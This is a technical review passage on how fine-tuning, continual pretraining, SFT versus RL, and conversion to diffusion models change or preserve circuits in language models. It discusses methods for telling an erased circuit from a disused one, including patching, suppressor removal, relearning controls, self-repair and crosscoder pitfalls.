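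Changing the training data can have a similar effect, even without fine-tuning for a special purpose. When Xu switched a GPT-2-sized model from one collection of web text to another, the gap between strong and weak directions moved from the third position to the second. This was a change in how the weights were moving, but Xu did not show that any particular circuit changed with it.

### Detection after the fact

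Nearly all of these methods find a transition only after it has happened. Progress measures for modular addition require knowing the finished algorithm. POLCA groups examples by their curves over the training run, and researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew about. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. Researchers who look back from a known event can easily find a signal that preceded it, but it is hard to tell how often that signal would appear when no event follows.

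Researchers have had some success forecasting behaviours. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much earlier the ability appeared, and could then predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Dong's timing rule comes closest to forecasting a mechanism, and one version needs only a single attention score from the first 0.4% of training. But the rule depends on knowing which head comes first and how much later the rest of the circuit follows, which researchers can learn only from models in which the circuit has already formed.

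## Fine-tuning experiments in which a known circuit is damaged or replaced

Researchers can map a circuit in a pretrained network, fine-tune the network, and then look for the circuit again. The training loss can keep falling while a circuit is damaged, and whether anyone notices depends on what else they test. A "silent" loss can therefore mean three different things:

- Visible failure: the training loss looks normal, but the model fails at the task that the circuit served, and a simple test of that task shows it.
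- Unmeasured failure: every test the developer runs looks normal, but the model has lost an ability that none of them covers.
- Hidden change: the model still performs the task, but a different circuit does the work.

Researchers can find an unmeasured failure by running more tests, but they have to look inside the network to find a hidden change, because it does not show up in ordinary tests of the task.

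### Training GPT-2 small on wrong names

The most direct way to damage a circuit is to train the model on wrong answers. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili did this with the name task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, whose circuit Wang and colleagues had already mapped head by head. They generated 6,360 correct sentences, such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca", and three corrupted sets of the same size:

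| Dataset | Second half of the sentence | What it was meant to disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Name Moving | "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Copying a name from the sentence |
| Subject Duplication | "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | Suppressing the repeated name |
| Duplication | "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | Detecting the repeated name |

After training, they searched for the circuit again by hand, with the same path-patching method that Wang and colleagues had used.

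For comparison, they first fine-tuned the model on the correct sentences. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three epochs and to 26.83 after 100. Most of the increase came from the original heads doing the same job more strongly. After 100 epochs, heads outside the original circuit added only about 0.4. Some backup name movers became regular name movers. Even the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, grew stronger.

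Subject Duplication did the most damage. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen to −11.06, or odds of more than 60,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. Much of the mechanism for copying names was still in use, but it now copied the wrong one. The name-mover heads promoted the repeated name and lowered the score of the other name. The negative name movers also reversed, so they still opposed the name movers. Ablating the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from the repeated name, no longer had a significant effect.

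With Name Moving, the right answer was a random name that did not appear in the sentence, so the model could do no better than spread probability over many names. The name movers lost the ability to copy the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now suppressed attention to both names instead of just one. After three epochs, the model's top five answers to one test sentence were Mary, Elizabeth, Melissa, Christine and Stephanie. The logit for Mary, the correct answer, was only 0.3 higher than the logit for Elizabeth, and this preference disappeared with more training.

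Fine-tuning on the Duplication dataset did not significantly change the circuit, possibly because the dataset's sentences contain no repeated name before the final word. The heads that detect repetition would have had nothing to detect, so training would have changed them little.

### How local the damage was

To locate the changes, Chhabra and colleagues used cross-model activation patching. They ran the original and corrupted models on the same sentence, then replaced one head's attention pattern or output in the original model with that from the corrupted model. If the logit difference fell, the change in that head was part of the damage. Most of the heads with the largest effects belonged to the original circuit. A few had not been part of it, including head 11 of layer 8, which had begun to copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

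Only the first MLP layer contributed significantly to the name task at any stage, and it works more like an extension of the embedding.

This is good evidence that the damage to the name task was concentrated in its circuit. However, fine-tuning may also have changed the rest of the network, because patching could only reveal changes that affected the choice between the two names and would have missed a head that had lost some unrelated function.

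MLP layers can be corrupted too, as the greater-than task shows. In this task, the model has to complete a date with a later year. The team found the circuits with EAP-IG and measured the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. This difference was 95% after three epochs of training on correct sentences, and −97% after three epochs on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 1712". Most attention heads dropped out of the circuit, but those that remained still attended to the starting year. The MLP layers, which had raised the scores of later years, now raised those of earlier years. In both tasks, the most important change was in the components that choose between the possible answers.

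### Recovery on clean data

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, for three epochs after Name Moving and five after Subject Duplication. Both performance on the name task and the original mechanism returned. The name movers copied the right name again, more strongly than in the original GPT-2 small. The circuits found after retraining had a faithfulness of 95% and 96% and resembled the original circuit, with some additional heads.

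On the greater-than task, three epochs of retraining brought the difference back up from −97% to 94%. The attention heads that had dropped out rejoined the circuit, and the MLP layers favoured later years again. By itself, the recovered circuit achieved 88% of the full model's performance.

The team calls this recovery neuroplasticity, after the brain's ability to reorganise itself. It shows that the damage was reversible, but the corrupted models may have either reactivated an old circuit still dormant in the weights or learned it again in the same heads. Three epochs of training on correct sentences had more than tripled the logit difference in an undamaged model, so the same training could also have rebuilt a lost circuit. Further tests are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

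In both tasks, anyone who tested the corrupted models on names or years would have noticed the failure at once. The change was harder to notice in the early stage of Name Moving, when the name movers had stopped copying the correct name but the model still ranked it first on the test sentence. The logit difference showed this change, but a test that looked only at the top answer would have missed it.

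But the model failed because the team had trained it to give wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence about whether ordinary fine-tuning damages circuits as a side effect. The study also examined three versions of GPT-2 that others had fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics and Wikipedia text. Their logit differences on the name task were 5.39, 4.5 and 3.46. Two had improved, and the third had not lost much.

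### Updating facts with familiar text

In continual pretraining, a more ordinary case, a developer trains an existing model further on new documents, often to update its factual knowledge. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi measured a model's knowledge after each epoch of this training.

The researchers selected 100 people and places and collected 9,171 Wikipedia articles that mention them from Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. They then replaced each article with its version of January 2, 2025. The new text was very similar in style and subject to the old, which should make the facts as easy as possible for a model to absorb. This similarity to the pretraining data is certain only for OLMo, which was pretrained on data from Dolma. The researchers traced circuits in Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose training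 data are not public but probably overlap heavily with Dolma.

The Llama model was trained for ten epochs with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to some of them. The additions affected only the query matrices, which help determine where a head attends, and the value matrices, which help determine what it copies. Any changes in the circuit therefore came from these additions.

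Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell steadily. Recall of facts about the 100 people and places rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth epoch and was still 40% at the tenth. Although the average was stable, the model repeatedly learned the facts about some of them and later forgot them. Meanwhile, the average score on two tests of general knowledge and social reasoning dropped from 50% to 36% after two epochs and to 26% after ten, when the model did no better than guessing on either test. The model may have lost some of its habit of answering with a single letter as well as some of its knowledge, because the team trained it on plain documents but scored it by looking for the letter of an answer.

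The team studied the circuits using sentences of the form "The name of the current head of state of France is", with 16 countries. At each epoch, they kept the 50,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. After the first epoch, most of the original circuit's edges had been replaced, and overlap with the original circuit continued to decline.

The team then compared how well three of these circuits worked by themselves at different epochs: the circuit from before training, the one from epoch 7, when recall was best, and the one from the end of training. They measured how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions. The epoch-7 circuit did best at epoch 7 and then got worse, while the other two did best in the last epochs.

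Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting the pathways for factual recall, which would explain why the model forgets new facts so quickly. Their comparison does not fit this conclusion well, because the original list of edges worked best near the end. If training had destroyed the original pathway, the list should have worked steadily worse. EAP-IG no longer ranked most of those edges among the top 50,000, but they could still carry the recall of these facts.

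The 16 questions were also a poor test of new knowledge. The answer key includes heads of state of the United States, Poland and Ireland who took office after the team downloaded the articles. Nearly all the others had been in office for years, so the model had probably learned their names during its original pretraining.

Unstable circuit discovery can also produce low overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that EAP-IG circuits differ significantly between samples of prompts from the same distribution, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an overlap of only 0.086 between circuits found in the same Llama model with different EAP-IG settings. Mousavi and colleagues kept their prompts and settings fixed and got the same results in five repetitions, but they repeated only the circuit search, not the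 training. A useful control would have been to train the same model on the old versions of the articles and measure how much the circuit changed when there was nothing new to learn.

The circuits for recalling heads of state kept working while their edges changed, which fits a hidden change. The drop in general skills is an unmeasured failure for any developer who measures only the loss or recall of the new facts. The team did not trace the circuits behind those skills, so there is no evidence of what happened to them.

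### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers commonly adapt models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that RL preserves earlier abilities better, even when both methods reach similar performance on the new task. They attribute this to KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

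$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the fine-tuned model's divergence from the original is about 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the larger this divergence was on the new task, the more the model forgot. RL tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT can move arbitrarily far from it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation based on a simplified mathematical model: SFT also fits the style of the example answers, which can disturb earlier predictions even if every example is correct.

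In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for an explanation in the circuits. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer science questions. To find circuits, they learned a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each attention head $h$:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

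Here $a_h^{\text{original}}$ is the head's activity on a chemistry question, and $a_h^{\text{altered}}$ is its activity on an altered version, such as one with a different molecule. A mask value of 1 replaces the head's activity completely. The search looks for the smallest set of replacements that makes the model give the answer to the altered question.

The team introduced differential circuit vulnerability, which describes how much more a circuit degrades under one training method than under another. They count a head as vulnerable if it belongs to the set

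$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{vuln}} = \{h : m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, a head with a mask value of 0.2 after SFT and 0.9 after RL would be vulnerable.

This definition leaves out the original model. If the head in the example also had a value of 0.2 before fine-tuning, SFT did not degrade it, and RL gave it a larger role. The team also calculated each head's change from its original value, which is the better measure of damage. These changes were almost unrelated to how necessary the head had been in the original model, so neither method concentrated its changes on the most important heads.

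The main results were:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – | 1.02 |
| After SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% | 1.04 |
| After RL | 296 | 68% | 51% | 1.12 |

The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of each circuit. The model has 576 attention heads, so a random set of 265 would contain, on average, 46% of the original circuit. The circuit after SFT is only 6 percentage points above chance, while the one after RL is about 17 points above. The larger size of the RL circuit accounts for part of the difference between the two methods in these data, but not all of it.

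A separate comparison across two epochs gave a similar result. SFT kept 63.5% of the original heads after the first epoch and 59.0% after the second, while RL kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. The two methods differed little when the model had learned little of the new task, but diverged once it scored above about 65%.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured faithfulness, which they define as the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, on the science task. Values near 1 mean that each circuit accounts for its own model's answers to science questions. They do not show whether the model still has its earlier abilities, so they cannot be used to compare how well the methods preserve those abilities.

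The study's explanation of forgetting has a similar problem. The team reports that SFT learned the new task faster than RL but forgot more across six benchmarks, including common sense, factual accuracy and programming. The paper gives no scores for these benchmarks, so readers cannot tell how much either model forgot. The team traced a circuit only for science questions, and that circuit contains about half of all heads. If SFT damaged the model's programming ability, a change in the science circuit would not show which programming mechanism was lost.

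It is also unclear whether RL preserved the original heads or restored them. According to the paper's methods, the team applied RL to the model after SFT. In that case, RL restored some of the heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. But in the plot, both training runs start at 100% of the original heads, as if each had begun with the original model.

The RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original model than the SFT model did, yet reportedly forgot less. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that preserved circuits may explain retention better than similar outputs do. They measured the divergence on the older abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so the result does not directly test the earlier theory.

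A developer who tested only science questions would miss the reported forgetting. The evidence also supports a hidden change in the science circuit itself, because the model got better at science questions while using a partly different set of heads. The study does not show that the forgetting and the circuit change have the same cause.

### Turning next-token predictors into diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and see only the text to the left. A masked diffusion model starts with blanked-out positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes convert an existing autoregressive model by training it further. The conversion is a much larger change than learning new facts, and researchers might expect it to replace most circuits.

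In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Kong, Lee and Jo compared two models of seven billion parameters with their converted versions. Dream comes from Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA comes from Llama 2. The team divided four tasks into two groups by how much the text after a missing token helps to predict it:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

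The first term is the model's uncertainty about token $x_t$ given only the text before it, and the second is its uncertainty given all the surrounding text. If the result is positive, the later text helps.

By this measure, the earlier text is enough for the name task and the greater-than task. The later text helps in the other two tasks, Countdown and semantic infilling. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8. In semantic infilling, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

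For each model and task, the team kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They also calculated how deep in the network the circuit was concentrated:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total score of the components in layer $l$. If layer 4 has a total score of 3 and layer 20 has a score of 1, the depth is 8. The results were as follows, with the values before and after conversion separated by an arrow:

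| Task | Converted model | Accuracy | Edge overlap | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Dream | 96% → 90% | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Name task | DiffuLLaMA | 97% → 88% | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Dream | 96% → 92% | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | DiffuLLaMA | 94% → 83% | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Dream | 24% → 48% | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | DiffuLLaMA | 25% → 32% | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
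| Infilling | Dream | 63% → 75% | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Infilling | DiffuLLaMA | 64% → 70% | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. Edge overlap alone does not support this division well, because in Dream the infilling circuit, which they count as rewired, has a higher overlap than the name-task circuit, which they count as preserved. Depth separates the groups better, since the circuits for Countdown and infilling moved to much earlier layers.

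For the name task, an ablation experiment provides stronger evidence than either measure. An overlap of 0.193 means that the two lists of 1,000 edges have about 320 in common. Ablating these shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen edges that the lists did not share left it at about 92%. Accuracy evidently depended heavily on the shared third of the circuit, so a mechanism can remain largely intact even when the overlap is low.

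The overlap also depended on how the team made the corrupted sentences. When they used a different method for the name task, the overlap rose to 0.390 for the same models. The depth of the circuit changed much less.

For Countdown, several results point to a real reorganisation. In Dream, the two circuits share only about 16 of their 1,000 edges, and the shift to earlier layers appeared in both converted models whether the team kept 50 edges or 1,000. Ablating the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of a converted model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while ablating random or later components left it at 89.4%. The starting accuracy is far above Dream's 48% on the full set of problems, so the ablation test must have used easier or preselected problems.

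The case for infilling is weaker. In the main analysis of Dream, which used three filling-in steps, the circuit moved from a depth of 13.7 to 3.8. With two or four steps, the depth after conversion was about 10.6, a shift of only three layers, compared with about four for greater-than. Kong and colleagues present this check as support for their conclusion, since the circuit still moved to earlier layers. But it also suggests that the size of the shift depends heavily on the settings, and that the line between preserved and rewired tasks is less clear than the main results imply.

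The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the direction in which the model can attend at the same time, so the study cannot show which change reorganised the circuits. Both converted models became somewhat worse at the name and greater-than tasks, whose circuits were supposed to be preserved, but improved at the tasks with the most rewiring. Changes in a circuit are therefore a poor guide to whether the model has lost an ability.

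Of the four experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of hidden change, at least for Countdown. The team selected 500 problems per task that both the original and the converted model solved, so the circuits differed even though both models answered correctly. The result is limited because only about a fifth of the Countdown problems met this condition, and the circuits behind the models' mistakes may have changed in other ways.

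## Telling a removed circuit from one that is no longer used

GPT-2 small lost its ability to pick the right name after fine-tuning on wrong ones, and a little retraining brought back both the ability and the original attention heads. The retraining may have rebuilt a mechanism that was gone from the weights (erasure) or reactivated one that was still there but no longer determined the output (disuse). The two look the same in behavioural tests because the model fails either way. The difference matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model to stop it doing something harmful, since a disused ability can return with little or no training.

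### Old mechanisms that survive fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning improves a model by forming a new circuit. They studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about things in a text. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes (for example, "The key is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q"), and the model had to say what one of them contained.

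"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all its weights. Training on arithmetic made the models considerably better at the box task, although the training examples didn't involve boxes.

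Using path patching, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads work out where in the list the right box appears, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses it to fetch the object. The team then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
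|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads had near-zero accuracy. In Goat and FLoat, the original circuit's heads alone did better than the full original Llama, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit. New searches in these two models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original heads.

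This is strong evidence that the circuit survived, at least in the attention heads (the MLP layers stayed in place throughout). But neither the conversations nor the arithmetic used for fine-tuning discouraged entity tracking, so we can infer little from this result about circuits that fine-tuning does discourage.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied that harder case in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

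When the model had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining, it soon failed at counting *a* during fine-tuning. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could still read off the number of *a*s. When the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored counting of *a* and damaged counting of *b*. Jain and colleagues call such a small, removable change a wrapper. They also wrote the counting program directly into the weights of other models, which still attended to *a* after fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

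Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate preserved the old ability less well. The probe became less accurate when the model could use that ability only for the add-one shortcut. Even this higher rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate, so the results may not extend to heavier fine-tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) still considered the evidence that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities to be inconclusive.

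### The same heads with different connections

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it something it does badly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses five kinds of problem on which Pythia-1.4B initially did poorly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised accuracy from 47% to 97% on sums with numbers up to 100, and from 19% to 93% on least common multiples.

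The team used EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges, to search for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. Faithfulness was above 80% at every checkpoint except for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, where it was 77.5%. In versions with larger numbers, faithfulness stayed above 70%. The model got most answers wrong before fine-tuning, so a faithful circuit from that stage is not a circuit for correct arithmetic.

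To measure how much the circuits changed, the team calculated

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,E}$$

where $c_1$ is the number of edges that changed between the first checkpoint and the second, $c_2$ the number that changed in the next step, and so on. $E$ is the number of edges in the first circuit, and $n$ is the number of steps. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 200 change in the first step and 100 in the second, the rate is 15%. The team calculated the same rate for nodes, which are the heads and MLP layers. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and changes of both kinds became rarer as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models.

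Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires components that stay in place. Part of the difference between how much nodes and edges change comes from how they count. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head can replace half its connections and still count as unchanged.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. When the five layers whose edges had changed most were given extra trainable parameters, accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five layers chosen at random. Edge changes evidently help identify layers where training is useful, but they do not show whether the old connections still work.

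Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found a similar mixture of old and new in two language models that judge whether scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, are malicious. The models were Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which had extra training on security texts, and Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fetterman used 293 pairs of malicious and benign scripts that contained the same suspicious-looking terms, so the terms alone did not reveal which script was malicious.

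In both models, the signal starts at head 11 of the first layer and reaches the output mainly through heads in layer 12. In Foundation-Sec, the most important of these later heads are 15, 5, 4 and 28, and patching them removed about 81% of the model's average preference for the verdict "malicious". In Llama, the main route runs through heads 28, 4 and 3. Patching this route changed 18 of 74 verdicts, while patching a wider set of heads changed 36. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the route and that security training concentrated it in fewer heads.

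Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec were trained separately from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, although Fetterman treats the Instruct model as the original. A route they share probably comes from the base model, but a difference could have arisen in the later training of either one. Head 3 may have dropped out of the route in Foundation-Sec, or Llama's instruction training may have added it.

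### Trying the old parts in the new model

Lists of heads and edges can suggest that a circuit has changed, but they cannot show whether it was erased or is no longer used. Running the old circuit inside the new model, as Prakash and colleagues did, is a more direct test. If the old heads can do the task by themselves, the mechanism is still in the weights. If they can do it but the full model fails, something outside the circuit must be interfering, which is a clear case of disuse.

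A poor result is harder to interpret, because either the mechanism is gone or one necessary step may have moved to a head outside the list while the rest of the circuit is intact. A good result can show that a mechanism is present, but not that the new model uses it. In Llama-7B, the test disables more than 900 other heads, and the remaining ones may behave differently than in normal operation.

Patching activations between the two models helps locate a change. A researcher can insert a head's output from the original model into the new one. If the right answer returns, later components can still use the signal, so the problem is in the head or before it. To tell which, the researcher can give the new model's head the input that the same head received in the original model. If it then produces its old output, its weights still work.

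Patching from the new model into the old one can show what has improved. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to that of the fine-tuned models. This worked because the models still represented the information in compatible ways. After heavier training, a patch might fail only because the representation had changed, so a failed patch is weak evidence that the circuit was erased.

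### Removing a suspected suppressor

If a wrapper is blocking an old ability, removing the wrapper should restore the ability, and amplifying the wrapper should weaken whatever remains of it. Recovery without any training is the best evidence that the circuit was unused rather than removed, because the model cannot have relearned the ability.

Jain and colleagues selected the neurons whose removal most improved counting of *a*. A wide enough search of this kind might assemble an ability that the model never had, though this is unlikely with only 5 to 15 neurons. Running the same search on a model that had never learned to count *a* would show whether the search can do this. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activity, may produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway.

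A failed search for a suppressor does not establish erasure either, since the suppression may be spread over many components.

### Relearning against a fair control

A model should relearn a disused ability faster than it would learn a new one. But comparing the model with a network that starts from random weights is too easy a test. Even if fine-tuning erased the name circuit from GPT-2 small, the model would still have representations of names and grammar, which would speed up relearning. A fair control is a model with similar training that never had the ability.

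In the counting experiment, the control learned to count *b* in pretraining and then needed 4,500 training steps to learn to count *a*, succeeding only at the higher learning rate. Models that had once counted *a* relearned it in 100 to 1,000 steps if they had also practised counting *b* often enough in pretraining. Those that had seen little of *b* needed 3,000 steps, so they were only 1.5 times as fast as the control.

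Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write simple stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again and had another language model judge the results. The control had never seen twists in pretraining:

| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
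| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first row shows one of the two fine-tuned models that started at the same level as the control. Four others still wrote twists in 31 to 69% of their stories, so they started ahead of it. Nearly all the reported percentages are what samples of 16 stories would give. If that was the sample size, 56% against 31% means nine stories against five. The loss curves are firmer evidence, with the fine-tuned models' loss dropping within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

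Even so, fast relearning shows only that something useful remained. A model might lose the mechanism for writing twists but keep a feature for recognising them, and so relearn faster than a control that has to learn both. Slow relearning is more informative, because if the model needs as long as a fair control, little of the old mechanism can have survived in a usable form.

### A head that has dropped out

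Suppose a name-mover head used to raise the right name's score by 2 logits, but after fine-tuning it raises it by only 0.1. A researcher can go through these questions in order:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the head produce its old output when it gets its input from the original model? | Disuse: the head works, but the change before it deprives it of the right signal | The head's own weights have changed, or it cannot read the old input |
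| Does removing a suspected suppressor restore the head's effect without training? | Disuse | The suppressor may be elsewhere, or there may be none |
| Does another head now do the same job, by a causal test? | Relocation | The model may have lost this step |
| Does the old circuit still do the task by itself? | Disuse of the circuit, perhaps without this head | Consistent with erasure, but also with one missing part |
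| Does the model relearn the task faster than a fair control? | Undecided: part of the mechanism or other useful features remain | Erasure, as far as these tests can show |

If the head raises the score by 1.9 logits when it receives its old input, it is almost unchanged, and the researcher should look at earlier components, such as the S-inhibition heads that normally direct its attention. If it still raises the score by only 0.1, the later questions matter, including whether the function moved elsewhere in the model. If it did, the model kept the function even if this head lost it permanently. Anyone claiming erasure therefore has to specify whether they mean one head's role or the whole mechanism.

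The table is lopsided because one successful reactivation is enough to show disuse, while erasure requires every reasonable attempt to fail.

### Backups that hide a head's importance

Researchers often ablate a head to see whether the new model still uses it. Self-repair, such as that of the backup name movers, can make the result misleading. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was ablated, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and might encourage backups.

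Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. They then calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the token's score after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the original effect.

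Some of this self-repair happens without any backup head. Before the model calculates its output scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 12, of which 0.5 is the head's direct effect. Removing the head leaves 11.5, and if the smaller divisor scales this up by 2%, the final score is 11.73, a fall of 0.27 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this step.

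A head can therefore be in use even if ablating it does little harm. Comparing ablation results between models can also mislead, because fine-tuning may change the backups but not the head. Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring the head's direct effect and by ablating likely backups along with the head.

### Features that only seem to be lost

Model diffing looks for differences between two models' features or circuits. One popular tool is the crosscoder, which fits a single dictionary of features to both models. Each feature has one strength on a given text but a separate direction in each model. To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

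$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

Here $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's directions in the original model and its chat version. If they have equal lengths, the value is 0.5, which indicates a shared feature. A value of 1 means that the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, and 0 means that it seems to exist only in the original. A 0 does not necessarily mean that the feature was erased.

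Minder and colleagues found that this measure can be badly wrong. Crosscoders commonly penalize the lengths of both directions to keep the number of active features low. This penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model where the feature is weak but still present. A crosscoder can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. The team compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most were affected by one of these problems.

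They focused on features that seemed new, but the penalty treats both models alike, so it should also make some shared features look lost. They saw direct signs of this: some pairs of features pointed in the same direction, but one was labelled as exclusive to the chat model and the other as exclusive to the original. Someone using the dictionary to compare the models would count each pair as one lost feature and one new feature, even though nothing had changed.

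A different training rule, BatchTopK, keeps only the strongest features in each batch and does not penalise length. It greatly reduced both problems, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts it for the same reason, but it does not remove every false positive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. A modified crosscoder found more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one, but also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

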